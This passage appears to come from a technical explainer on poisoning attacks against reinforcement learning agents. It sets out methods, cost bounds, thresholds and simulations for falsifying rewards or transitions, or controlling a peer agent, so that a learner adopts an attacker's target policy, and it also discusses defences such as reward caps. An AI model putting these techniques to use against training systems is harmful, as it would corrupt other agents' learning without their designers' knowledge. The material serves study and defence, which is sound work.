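B(s) is the average value of the next state if the learner takes the target action, and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest state values under the target policy. The left side is roughly how much higher the target action's Q-value would be than action a's if a led to the sink almost every time. The target action's Q-value can be higher because its immediate reward is higher or because it leads to states with higher values.

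D is the longest average travel time between any two states under the target policy. A neighbour that takes action a in state s follows the target policy until it returns to s, so it returns at least once every 1 + D steps on average. The right side therefore multiplies the margin, which is measured in average reward, by 1 + D to give a lead in Q-value that is certain to be large enough.

In the two-state example, the learner needs 10 steps on average to get from poor to rich, so D is 10. The left side of the condition is 0.1 − δ for both non-target actions. The condition therefore guarantees success for margins up to (0.1 − δ)/11, or about 0.009, which matches the direct calculation. It will often be stricter than necessary in larger environments, where the longest journey may be much longer than the journey back to a particular state. It also covers only attacks that leave the target actions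 alone, and the attacker can get much larger margins by changing those actions.

### Why the best attack is hard to find

Averaging two successful attacks gives another successful attack if they change only rewards, but may not if they change transitions. For example, a building might have a left and a right corridor, each with a door to the same prize. One attack makes the target action lead to the left corridor and opens the left door. Another does the same on the right. Under either attack, a learner that takes the target action reaches the prize nearly every time. Under their average, it enters each corridor half the time and finds the door there open half the time, so it reaches the prize only half the time. If a rival action reaches the prize three times in four, both original attacks succeed and their average fails.

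Probabilities along a path multiply, so when an attacker changes transitions, the optimisation problem multiplies the unknown share of time spent in each state by the unknown transition probabilities out of that state. This makes the problem non-convex in general. Improving an attack in small steps, which works for rewards, can therefore miss the one that changes the transitions least.

The difficulty disappears when the attacker leaves the target actions alone, whether or not the attack also changes rewards. The target policy's score, state values and travel times then stay as they were, and the attacker can calculate them in advance. Only the neighbour's share of steps in state s still depends on the attack, and for average reward it obeys

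1/μ(s) = 1 + Σ P̂(s, a, s′) T(s′, s)

where T(s′, s) is the average time the target policy takes to get from s′ to s. This is the average gap between visits, which consists of one step for action a and then the known journey back. It is linear in the poisoned probabilities, and so the whole constraint becomes linear. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the problem then splits into |S| × (|A| − 1) small convex problems, one for each non-target action, which the attacker can solve separately.

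An approximate method handles the unrestricted problem. It generates candidate environments in which the target policy already scores better, solves the easy non-target problem starting from each one, and keeps the attack that changes the original environment least. The attacks it finds work, but one that requires a smaller change may exist.

### Changing rewards and transitions together

The 2021 version of the work lets the attacker change both and puts a price on each. The cost for one action in one state is

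C_r × |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p × Σ |P̂(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)|

where C_r is the price of changing a reward by 1 and C_p is the price of changing probabilities by a total of 1. The attack cost combines these amounts over all states and actions with the power p, as before. If one of the prices goes to infinity, the attacker can afford only the other kind of change.

Cutting a reward by 1 costs C_r and lowers the Q-value by 1. Redirecting one full unit of probability from state s′ to the state with the lowest value costs 2C_p and lowers the Q-value by γ(V(s′) − V_min). Transitions are therefore the cheaper way to lower a Q-value when

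γ × C_r × (V(s′) − V_min) > 2 × C_p.

With C_r = 3 and C_p = 1 in the two-state example, where the two values differ by 1, the rule favours changing transitions for both non-target actions, because 3 is greater than 2. This is the better choice for moving when poor. Redirecting 0.9 of the probability back to the poor state has an attack cost of 1.8, whereas cutting the reward by the required penalty of 1.0 has an attack cost of 3.0.

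For staying when rich, the rule is misleading at a margin of 0.1 because it ignores the margin. Sending the learner away from the rich state lowers the Q-value of staying there, but it also makes visits rarer, and a rarely visited state needs a larger lead in Q-value. The target policy earns an average of 0.1, so the average for always staying must drop to 0. That policy's only reward comes from staying when rich, so its average remains positive as long as that reward is positive, however rarely the learner collects it. The attacker therefore has to cut the reward by 1.0 regardless of the transitions. The lowest-cost attack on non-target actions changes transitions for one action and rewards for the other, with a total cost of 4.8, compared with 6.0 for changing rewards alone.

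Rakhsha and colleagues use the rule to construct an attack that always works, though it is not always the cheapest. For each non-target action, the attacker starts with the next state of highest value, cuts its probability to the fraction δ and sends the rest to the state of lowest value. The attacker continues down the list while the rule favours transitions and the total fall in Q-value doesn't exceed what the attack needs. A reward cut supplies the remainder. The cost of this attack is the upper limit in the paper's first theorem:

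[(1 − γ + γδα) / (2/C_r + γ(V_max − V_min)/C_p)] × ‖χ₀‖∞ ≤ attack cost ≤ ‖C_p G + C_r (χ_β − F)‖p

On the right, G is the total change in each action's probabilities, and F is the resulting fall in Q-value. χ_β is the required penalty, with a larger allowance for the margin because neighbours may visit a state less often after the attack. The reward cut has to supply the difference, χ_β − F.

On the left, χ₀ is the required penalty without any margin, so it measures how far the target action trails before the attack. The denominator describes how much the attacker can achieve per unit of attack cost. A larger denominator makes the lower limit smaller. This happens when changes add little to the attack cost, or when state values differ a lot, since redirecting probability then has a greater effect. The overlap α between transitions is multiplied by δ because an attacker who can change transitions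 can also reduce their overlap to a fraction δ of its original value.

These limits can be far apart. In the two-state example with a margin of 0.1, C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the lower limit on the largest cost for a single action is about 0.00001 and the upper limit is 4.8. Changing all four rewards by 0.5, as in the previous section, costs 1.5. For average reward, the lower limit approaches zero as δ does, so it is not very informative about an attacker who faces few restrictions. With discounting, the lower limit again stays above zero.

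### What the offline simulations found

Rakhsha and colleagues compared the attacks on the four-state chain and nine-state navigation task they had used for the reward attack, again varying the margin and the reward of one state. They set C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, and measured the largest cost for any single action.

The joint attacks and the reward attack succeeded at every margin. On the chain, the transition-only attack failed for margins above 0.75. In the 2020 paper, the limit on the same chain was 0.85 for average reward. Both limits come from the approximate search, so attacks may still exist at larger margins, but the results are consistent with the theory that changing transitions alone cannot force everything.

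In the simulations, the joint attack had the lowest cost, often by a wide margin. An exact joint attack can never cost more than a reward-only or transition-only attack, because the attacker can always choose to use only one kind of change. The size of the saving depends on how much weight the cost gives each kind of change, and the weights used here favour changing transitions. Redirecting all of an action's probability costs 2, the same as changing its reward by only 0.67. The joint attack also cost much less when it could change target actions than when it could not, as in the two-state example.

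These savings take more computing time:

| Attack on the chain | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 126.97 s |
| Both, non-target actions only | 0.06 s | 1.27 s |
| Both, all actions | 8.35 s | 273.20 s |

Taking four and a half minutes to solve the problem is no obstacle to an attacker who needs to solve it only once. The attacker must also be able to change the transitions, which is the more serious limit.

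### Acting through a second agent

Few attackers have that much control. Learners often compute their rewards internally, and outside a simulator an attacker can rarely set the transitions of a complex environment at will. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls only a second agent, the peer, which shares the environment with the learner during training.

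The learner's reward and next state depend on both its own action and the peer's. While the peer's policy is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary environment whose rewards and transitions are averages over the peer's actions. The attacker changes these averages by changing the peer's policy, without altering the rules of the environment. The attack cost measures how far the peer's action probabilities depart from those of its default policy.

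In the paper's simplest example, the peer chooses a or b, and the learner chooses a, b or nothing. The learner gets 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and r, a number between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. The peer normally plays a, so the learner does too. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing. The learner can always average at least 0.5 by matching the peer's more frequent action, so the attack is possible only if r is at least 0.5 + ε, where ε is the margin by which doing nothing must beat the other actions. If r is 0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the peer has to play b in 40% to 60% of rounds. An attacker who could change rewards could instead raise r above 1.

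Larger problems can be much harder. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any peer policy can force the target policy. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an attack problem. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. An attacker can easily check a proposed attack, at least if every policy visits every state, because it again needs to compare the target policy only with its neighbours. Finding an attack is hard because the peer's behaviour affects both the learner's rewards and the states the learner visits. This hardness protects the learner only to a limited extent, since NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and an attacker may face an easy one.

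The problem is easy when the peer affects the learner's rewards but not its transitions. A linear program then finds the peer policy that gives the target policy its largest margin. If this margin is at least ε, the attack is possible, and the attacker can usually reduce the cost by mixing that peer policy with the peer's default one. The paper uses such a mixture to derive an upper bound on the cost.

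It also proves a lower limit that holds whenever an attack exists:

attack cost ≥ (1 − γ)/2 × ‖χ₀‖∞ / (‖R‖∞ + γ‖V‖∞)

Here ‖R‖∞ is the learner's largest reward in absolute value, and ‖V‖∞ is its largest state value in absolute value when the peer follows its default policy and the learner follows the target policy. The reward term appears because the peer can affect the learner's rewards only by choosing among those the environment already offers. If these rewards are small compared with the target policy's initial disadvantage, the peer has to change its behaviour a lot.

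For small environments, the researchers search for an attack by repeatedly making small changes to the peer's policy. For each change, they hold the learner's visits to the states fixed, which makes the problem convex, and then recalculate the visits. They tried this on a two-agent version of the navigation task and on a warehouse task in which the learner decides how many items to buy while the attacker controls demand. By default, demand was random. The target policy was to restock to seven items whenever there were fewer.

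In both tasks, the search found lower-cost attacks than simple fixed strategies did, and it did better than versions that ignored the cost or took large steps. Large steps made results especially unreliable in the warehouse, where some policies never visit some states. Attacks had a higher cost, and the search sometimes found none, when the learner could settle on a slightly inferior policy, because the attacker then needed a larger margin. The same happened when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time.

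For continuous environments, Mohammadi and colleagues trained two neural networks in alternation, one to play the peer and one to model the learner. The learner's network got five times as much training so that it could adapt to each change in the peer. In the test tasks, the learner earned more the closer it got to a goal, and the attacker wanted it to stop a certain distance away. The peer's default behaviour was to go to the goal and stay there. When training put enough weight on the attack's success relative to imitating this default, the trained peer brought new learners closer to the target policy than random or hand-written peers did. In the one-dimensional task, it also did better than a peer trained against a learner with fixed random behaviour. In the two-dimensional task, the two trained peers did about equally well, so an accurate model of the learner did not always help the attacker.

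## What does it cost to steer a learner while it is learning?

An online attacker poisons the environment one step at a time because it cannot give the learner a false description of the whole environment, but it can get the same result. In Rakhsha and colleagues' scheme, the attacker first computes a poisoned environment in which the target policy beats every other policy by the margin ε. Then, whenever the learner takes action a in state s, the attacker supplies the poisoned reward R̂(s, a) and draws the next state from the poisoned probabilities for that action.

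The learner then faces an ordinary environment with fixed rules, so any guarantee its designers proved for such environments still holds. A guarantee of low regret helps the attacker, because the target policy is the best one in the poisoned environment and the learner can keep its regret low there only by following that policy nearly all the time. The attacker has to keep the poisoned environment fixed, since these guarantees may fail if the rules change during learning.

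### From regret to deviations

For learners that maximise average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that

expected share of deviations ≤ μmax / (ε × T) × (expected regret + 2‖V‖∞)

after T steps. The regret is the learner's regret in the poisoned environment, and ‖V‖∞ is the largest state value there, in absolute size, under the target policy. The factor μmax is a share of steps. For each neighbour of the target policy, take the share of steps it spends in the state where it differs from the target. For the target policy itself, take the share it spends in its most visited state. μmax is the largest of these numbers.

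The proof first shows that a learner loses at least ε/μmax in long-run reward each time it deviates from the target policy. By the identity for neighbours, the target action's lead in Q-value equals the target policy's lead in score divided by a share of steps. The lead in score is at least ε and the share is at most μmax, so the lead in Q-value, which is the reward lost by deviating once, is at least ε/μmax.

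These losses must show up in the regret. If ρ is the target policy's average reward, the equation for Q-values rearranges to

ρ − R̂(s, a) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [expected value of the next state − V(s)].

The left side is what this step adds to the regret. On the right, the first bracket is zero if the learner takes the target action and at least ε/μmax if it deviates. The second bracket is the change in state value from this step to the next. Over a whole run these changes cancel, except for the difference between the last state's value and the first's, which is at most 2‖V‖∞. So, in expectation,

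number of deviations × ε/μmax ≤ regret + 2‖V‖∞,

which rearranges to the bound above.

The extra term is needed because a learner can deviate just before the end of the run, collect a high immediate reward and stop before the consequences arrive. Such a deviation does not appear in the regret. The term does not grow with T, so it matters less in longer runs. The argument holds however the learner chooses its actions, including at random or based on everything it has seen.

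The example with a rich and a poor state shows how slowly this can work. The target policy spends nine steps in ten in the poor state, so μmax is 0.9. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the learner's regret after T steps is 10√T. Deviations then make up at most 90/√T of all steps, which is 9% after a million steps and 0.9% after a hundred million. The extra term adds at most 16 deviations. The proof also holds with the neighbours' shares of steps in place of μmax. Both are 0.5 here, which lowers the limits to 5% and 0.5%.

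A regret of 10√T is an optimistic assumption compared with what theorists can guarantee. UCRL, a standard algorithm for average reward, acts as if the most favourable environment consistent with its data were the true one. With probability at least 1 − q, its regret satisfies

regret ≤ 34 × D* × |S| × √(|A| × T × log(T/q)),

where D* is the environment's diameter, the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between when the learner takes the quickest route. In the two-state example D* is only 1.1. Even so, with q = 0.05 the formula allows a regret of about 440,000 after a million steps. The bound on deviations then comes to about four million, more than the number of steps. The theory therefore shows that the attacker wins eventually, but it promises nothing about the first million steps, even in one of the smallest environments possible. Actual regret is often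 far below such guarantees, so an attacker may succeed much sooner than the theory can prove.

### Learners that discount the future

For learners that maximise discounted reward, the researchers instead count suboptimal steps, in which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take in that state. A policy is near-optimal if its score is within some tolerance of the best score.

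In the poisoned environment, every other policy is worse than the target policy by at least ε. If the tolerance is slightly below ε, only the target policy is near-optimal, so the number of suboptimal steps equals the number of deviations from it. Rakhsha and colleagues make a small error by setting the tolerance to exactly ε. An attack with the lowest possible cost will usually leave some neighbouring policy worse by exactly ε, and that policy would also count as near-optimal. Setting the tolerance slightly lower fixes the proof.

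Q-learning shows what the count looks like for a familiar algorithm. After some number of steps N, its estimated Q-values are, with high probability, accurate enough that the policy it considers best is near-optimal. It still explores, however, by taking a random action with probability β at each step. The expected number of suboptimal steps after T steps is therefore at most

N + β × (T − N).

If β never changes, this limit grows in proportion to T, and the share of deviations may level off near β instead of falling to zero. With β = 0.001, the learner deviates up to 1,000 times in every million steps after it has settled. The attack fails under the strict definition of success, which requires deviations to grow more slowly than T, but most attackers would probably be satisfied with a learner that does what they want 99.9% of the time.

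### Why the cheapest offline attack is expensive online

Both kinds of guarantee apply to any poisoned environment in which the target policy beats the others by the margin, including the one that requires the smallest changes offline. But as in the bandit case, an online attacker who alters target actions has to keep making changes for as long as the learner follows the target policy.

In the two-state example, the attack that minimizes the largest change to any reward alters all four rewards by 0.5. Against an online learner, the attacker changes the reward by 0.5 at every step, for a total of 500,000 after a million steps and 50 million after a hundred million. The attack that minimizes the sum of the changes also averages 0.5 per step, because it raises the reward for staying when poor by 0.56, and a learner that follows the target policy takes that action in nine steps out of ten.

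A non-target-only attack lowers the rewards of the two non-target actions by 1.0 instead. Its largest change is twice as big, but the attacker changes a reward only when the learner deviates from the target policy. If the learner's regret after T steps is 10√T, the total change is at most 90,000 after a million steps and 900,000 after a hundred million, or 0.009 per step. A learner that has settled on the target policy earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 0.9. The non-target-only attack requires less total change once the learner has deviated in fewer than half of its steps, so the other attacks require less only if the learner is slow to adopt the target policy or the run ends early.

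The 2021 version of the work states this for attacks on rewards, transitions or both. Let c be the largest cost, in the non-target-only attack, of altering any one action in one state. Then

expected average cost ≤ (c / T) × [ (μmax/ε) × (expected regret + 2‖V‖∞) ]^(1/p).

The term in square brackets limits the number of deviations. For p = 1, where the attack cost is the sum of the costs at each step, the formula multiplies this limit by the largest possible cost of a single deviation. Larger values of p give less weight to many small costs. For example, if regret grows like √T, the total cost grows like √T for p = 1 but only like the fourth root of T for p = 2. For discounted learners, the number of suboptimal steps replaces the term in square brackets. When the attacker changes only rewards, c is the largest required penalty.

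A larger margin can only raise the cost of the best offline attack, but online it also reduces the number of deviations while raising the cost of each one. In the two-state example, the required penalty for each non-target action is 0.8 + 2ε and the limit on deviations is proportional to 1/ε, so the limit on total cost falls as the margin grows if the learner's regret stays fixed. However, larger penalties widen the range of rewards, which probably increases regret. If regret grows in proportion to that range, the limit on total cost is lowest at a margin of about 0.6, where it is half as high as at 0.1. The attacker then has to cut the reward for each non-target action by 2.0, twice the cut required at 0.1.

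*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) applies the same mechanism to learners that play in episodes. The attacker looks for reward changes that give the target policy the largest possible lead over other policies while preserving its rewards in the states it visits. If the attacker can make this lead positive, a no-regret learner plays the target policy in all but a vanishing share of its T episodes, and the attacker changes no rewards in the episodes where it does. The paper calls an environment attackable if some attack achieves this at a total cost that grows more slowly than T.

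These costs don't include the effort of maintaining access. In a long run, the attacker may go thousands of steps without tampering, but must still be able to falsify the feedback when the learner deviates. In the two-state example, if the attacker leaves while the learner is still exploring, the learner will eventually find that staying in the rich state gives a reward of 1 and start to abandon the target policy. An attacker with temporary access therefore needs training to end, or the learner to stop exploring, before that access runs out.

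### Leaving target actions alone also makes the attack easier to compute

The non-target-only restriction also makes the attacker's problem convex and splits it into |S| × (|A| − 1) small problems, even when the attack changes both rewards and transitions. For average reward, the attack on action a in state s succeeds if

R̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s, a, s′) × [V(s′) + ε × T(s′, s)] ≤ V(s) + ρ − ε.

The constraint is linear because its only unknowns, R̂ and P̂, are never multiplied together. It involves just one action in one state, as does each amount in the attack cost, so the attacker can treat the actions separately. Rakhsha and colleagues derive a similar linear constraint for discounted reward.

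The number in square brackets measures how useful a next state is to the attacker, and lower is better. A state is more useful if it has a low value and if the target policy returns from it to s quickly. If returning takes a long time, the learner is rarely in s, and its choice there has little effect on its average reward.

In the two-state example, the poor state has a value of −0.1 under the target policy and the rich state has a value of 0.9. Getting from poor to rich takes 10 steps on average. For staying when rich, with a margin of 0.1, the bracket is −0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 for the poor state and 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 for the rich one, so redirecting the learner achieves nothing here. With a larger margin, sending the learner to the poor state would make the attack harder.

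For moving when poor, the bracket is −0.1 for the poor state and 1.01 for the rich one, so redirecting the learner works well. With the unit costs used earlier, the joint attack restricted to non-target actions costs at most 3.0 each time the learner deviates, whereas changing all four rewards by 0.5 costs 1.5 at every step.

The restriction also limits how much an attack on transitions can slow the learner down. Rare transitions can increase the diameter and with it UCRL's regret, but a non-target-only attack does not change the target policy's transitions, so the learner can always travel by following that policy. The diameter therefore cannot exceed the target policy's longest travel time. In the two-state example, this limit is 10 steps, compared with a diameter of 1.1 before the attack, so the attack could still make UCRL's regret bound about nine times as large.

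### What happened in simulation

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the online attacks on the same four-state chain and nine-state navigation task as before. They set the reward to −2.5 in the state whose reward they had previously varied, used a margin of 0.1 and averaged the results over 20 runs. The attacker did not use any knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

In the 2020 experiments, a UCRL learner was tested against attacks on rewards alone and on transitions alone, each in a non-target-only form and an unrestricted form. The non-target-only attacks made the learner follow the target policy, and their average cost per step kept falling. The total cost of the unrestricted attacks grew linearly with time, as the theory predicts.

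The 2021 experiments repeated the comparison for attacks that change rewards and transitions together, and added a Q-learning learner with a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant exploration rate of 0.001. Against UCRL, the share of deviations and the average cost of the non-target-only attack again kept falling. Against Q-learning, both fell and then levelled off because the learner never stopped exploring. With two actions per state, a random choice picks the target action about half the time, so the learner should still deviate on roughly one step in 2,000 once it has settled. The attacker's total cost then grows in proportion to time, but very slowly.

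These results confirm the predicted pattern in two very small environments. They are weak evidence about which learners are easiest to attack, as the researchers acknowledge, because the experiments used only one algorithm for each kind of reward. The comparison between UCRL and Q-learning is also unfair, because the two learners had different objectives and the levelling-off depends on one setting. Q-learning might not level off if it gradually reduced its exploration.

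### What the guarantees take for granted

The guarantees hold for a white-box attacker, who can compute the penalties before the learner starts. If an attacker has to estimate a penalty and sets it too low, another policy may still earn more than the target policy, and a low-regret learner will then tend to follow that policy instead.

As in the offline case, the proofs assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. They therefore don't cover a maze in which the learner stays at the exit forever, or a task in which a robot can break beyond repair.

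Finally, the attacker must be able to lower rewards as far as necessary. A learner that rejects rewards below 0, or treats them as 0, would never receive the reward of −1 that the non-target-only attack needs in the two-state example.

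## Does a cap on each reward change protect the learner, and does watching the learner help the attacker?

A designer who cannot stop tampering may still be able to limit its size, for instance by checking each reward against a second sensor and rejecting it if the two differ too much. Suppose the attacker can change the reward at each step by at most Δ, which from here on means this cap and not the shortfall in Q-value it stood for in the batch attack. A limit on the range of the rewards is a different restriction. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that under a range limit, changing rewards alone cannot guarantee that the attack succeeds.

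A cap on each reward change can stop some attackers. In the example with a rich and a poor state, no set of poisoned rewards gives the target policy its margin if every change is below 0.5. But that attacker chooses the poisoned rewards in advance and never revises them. Zhang and colleagues study an attacker that instead watches a Q-learner's table and picks each change based on the table's current contents. Such an attack is adaptive, while a fixed attack always makes the same change for the same state and action.

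After each step, the learner updates one entry of its table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + δ + γ × highest Q-value in the next state]

Here δ is the attacker's change, between −Δ and Δ, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. As before, the learner explores with probability β.

Zhang and colleagues count the steps at which the table fails to rank the target action first in at least one state the attacker cares about. The attack succeeds if the expected number of these steps stays finite, however long the run. A wrong ranking counts even if the learner isn't visiting that state, but a random exploratory action doesn't. The size of each reward change doesn't affect the count, so an attacker may use the full cap at every step without penalty.

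### How far can capped changes move the Q-values?

After enough steps, every entry in the table lies within Δ/(1 − γ) of its true value Q*(s, a), whatever the attacker does. To see why, we can compare the attacked learner with a hypothetical second learner that goes through the same states and actions but always receives the true reward plus Δ. Both learners start with the same table. The update rule gives a higher result when the reward or the old Q-values are higher, so the attacked learner's entries can never exceed the second learner's.

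The second learner faces an ordinary environment in which every reward is Δ higher, so Q-learning converges to values that are higher by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). A third learner that always receives Δ less gives the lower limit in the same way. With γ = 0.9, a cap of 0.01 keeps every Q-value within 0.1 of its true value.

The proof requires that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks towards zero, but not too fast. The proof's only assumption about the attacker is the cap, so the limit holds even if the attacker sees the whole table.

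### Three thresholds

To make the target action overtake the best action in some state, the attacker can raise the first by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower the second by at most the same amount. If the gap between them is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), the attack fails. This gives two safe levels for the cap:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest value, over all states, of Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, second-best action)

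Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest value, over all states, of Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

If the cap is below Δ₁, the attacker cannot change which action ranks first in any state, so the learner eventually finds the true best policy. If it is below Δ₂, at least one target action permanently ranks below another action, but the learner may not settle on the best policy.

A third threshold guarantees that the attacker wins:

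Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest value, over all states, of Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

A fixed attack works when Δ exceeds Δ₃. It uses the construction behind the batch attack's upper limit, raising the Q-value of every target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowering all other Q-values by the same amount. This closes a gap of 2Δ/(1 + γ), which is enough above Δ₃. The attacker then computes the rewards that produce these Q-values. Each reward equals a Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ. Because the poisoned rewards stay fixed during learning, Q-learning converges to the intended Q-values.

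The vacuum cleaner example shows how far apart these thresholds can be. With γ = 0.9, thorough cleaning has a value of 6.90 in the charged state and light cleaning has a value of 6.55, a gap of 0.345 before rounding. In the low state, docking has a value of 6.21 and carrying on has a value of 4.21, a gap of 2. The table gives the thresholds for two target policies and the smallest cap that permits any fixed attack.

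| Target policy | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Smallest cap for a fixed attack | Δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lightly when charged, dock when low | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.328 |
| Clean thoroughly when charged, carry on when low | 0.017 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.900 |

For the first target, a cap of 0.35 lets the attacker raise the value of light cleaning to 6.74 and lower that of thorough cleaning to 6.71. Light cleaning then leads by 0.024, which equals 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). *When Can You Poison Rewards?* later derived the same formula from its more general test.

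Whenever the target policy differs from the best one, Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂, a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. Between Δ₂ and Δ₃, the theorems don't establish whether the attack succeeds. The safety guarantee covers even an attacker who can hold one action at its highest possible value and another at its lowest. That may be impossible if both actions lead to the same next state, because that state's value raises or lowers both. The success guarantee covers only one particular attack method.

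For fixed attacks, the threshold cap can be calculated. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied learners that receive falsified costs, and Zhang and colleagues credit their method with finding the fixed attack that works under the smallest cap. For the vacuum cleaner's first target, this attack raises the reward for light cleaning by 0.172 and cuts the rewards for thorough cleaning and docking by the same amount, which produces a tie. Any larger cap lets light cleaning win. It is not known whether an adaptive attack could succeed with a cap between 0.017 and 0.172.

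A cap can also increase the total size of the changes a successful attack must make, which is the measure used earlier for online attacks. An attacker who leaves target actions alone has to cut the reward for thorough cleaning by about 0.41. If the cap is 0.2, a fixed attack must also change the rewards of target actions, so it has to keep making changes after the learner has settled on the target policy.

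Based on the first threshold, Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards so that the best action leads the others by a wide gap. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise Δ₁ tenfold, but this helps only if the cap stays the same. For example, a monitor that allows errors of up to 5% would let the attacker's changes grow with the rewards.

### Why a fixed attack can take so long

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the next problem with a chain of five states, in which the learner can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right end gives 1. The best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should move left into the wall. On this chain, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132.

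The attacker has to teach an action in a state the learner hardly ever visits. A learner that already follows the target policy elsewhere heads for the goal, and moves left, away from it, only when exploring at random. In the paper's analysis, each episode starts next to the goal and the learner explores on 10% of its steps, so it moves left with probability 0.05. It takes 20 steps on average to move one state left, another 400 to reach the next state, and another 7,620 to reach the wall. Each state added to the chain multiplies the average number of steps for the final move by about 19.

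This agrees well with the simulation, in which a fixed attack with a cap of 0.2 left the learner off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps on average. In general, Zhang and colleagues bound the number of off-target steps by a multiple of L⁵, where L is the number of steps the learner needs to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states. An upper bound cannot by itself prove that fixed attacks are slow, but the chain shows that they are in at least some environments.

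### Securing one state at a time

An attacker who sees the table can lead the learner to the states that matter. The Fast Adaptive Attack does this with three devices.

The simplest attack is a greedy correction. If the learner takes the action the attacker wants, the attacker adds just enough reward to put that action ahead of all others after the update. If the learner takes another action, the attacker subtracts just enough to put that action behind the wanted one. When no correction is needed, the attacker changes nothing. With |A| actions available, this takes at most |A|/(1 − β) visits to a state on average.

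Greedy corrections towards the target policy would not be enough on the chain, because they would teach the learner to move right, which would keep it away from the wall. The attacker therefore picks one target state and temporarily teaches the learner the quickest route there. Once the learner arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action. The attacker then repeats this for the next target state, using a new route that keeps the target actions already taught.

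The attack also secures the target states in a particular order. It starts with the one furthest from the learner's starting point and works back, so that the states already secured do not lie on the shortest routes to the remaining ones. If the attacker began with the second state from the left and taught the learner to move right there, it would block the way to the leftmost state.

For k target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of off-target steps is at most

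k|S||A|H/(1 − β) + |A|/(1 − β) × (|A|/β)^k × D

where |S| is the number of states, H is the longest an episode can last, and D is the longest average travel time between two states when the learner takes the quickest route but still explores. The first term covers the time spent teaching routes. The second covers travel, and it is the reason the attacker can have only a few target states. With two actions and 10% exploration, every additional target state multiplies this term by 20. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the total is polynomial in environments such as grid worlds, where travel times and episode lengths are also polynomial.

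The factor of 20 comes from a pessimistic proof that allows for any order of the target states. In a bad order, the learner might have to explore to get past a secured state. On the five-state chain, where all four states before the goal are target states, the bound exceeds 350,000 steps, but the attack needed only about 30.

It also needs a much higher cap. The theorem assumes that the attacker can always make the full correction, which requires a cap of at least Δ₄, a fourth threshold. Δ₄ has no formula, but Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that it is 1 on the chain, more than seven times Δ₃ and as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

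Δ₄ depends on the learner as well as the environment, because the reward change needed to shift a Q-value in one visit equals that shift divided by the learning rate. The experiments used a very high rate of 0.9, at which a single reward almost overwrites the old estimate. At a rate of 0.01, the same shift in one visit would require a change 90 times as large. An attacker facing a slow learner must therefore make larger changes or spend more visits on each state.

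### What watching the learner gains

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks at equal caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones. Raising the cap helped the fixed attacks only a little but made the adaptive ones far faster. With a cap of 1, the Fast Adaptive Attack left the learner off target for 30.4 steps on average, compared with 9,430 for the fixed attack with a cap of 0.2, but this comparison overstates the value of watching the learner because the caps differ.

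Every attack in this comparison kept the learner on the attacker's target for most of the run, even with the cap at 0.1, which is below Δ₃. The researchers conclude that the thresholds for success are not tight. That is consistent with the theory, which doesn't imply that attacks below Δ₃ must fail, but a run of 100,000 steps can't show that an attack would keep working indefinitely.

In another test, they used chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with a cap of 2, large enough for every attack to work. Off-target time grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best fixed attack they found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks, which is better than the theorem guarantees. However, a chain is close to the worst case for a fixed attack, because the state that matters is at the far end of a single path that the target policy avoids. Watching the learner should help the attacker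 less where the learner passes through every state anyway.

### The attacker as a second learner

The Fast Adaptive Attack is designed by hand, and better attacks may exist. Finding one means solving a Markov decision process. Its state consists of the environment's current state, the learner's action, the next state, the true reward and the learner's whole Q-table. The attacker's action is the change δ to the reward. The learner's update rule is part of the transitions, because each δ alters the Q-table and so affects what the learner does next.

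Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. A penalty of 1 for every off-target step gives the algorithm little guidance, because a table that is almost right gets the same penalty as one that is completely wrong. They replaced it with a penalty that adds up how far the target actions' values in the table fall below those of the other actions.

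In four tests, on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a 10-by-10 grid with two different targets, TD3 alone never got the learner to adopt all the target actions. It seems to have missed target states that the learner rarely visits. It did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned a correction to that attack. On the five-state chain with a cap of 1, this combination cut the off-target time from about 30 steps to 13.

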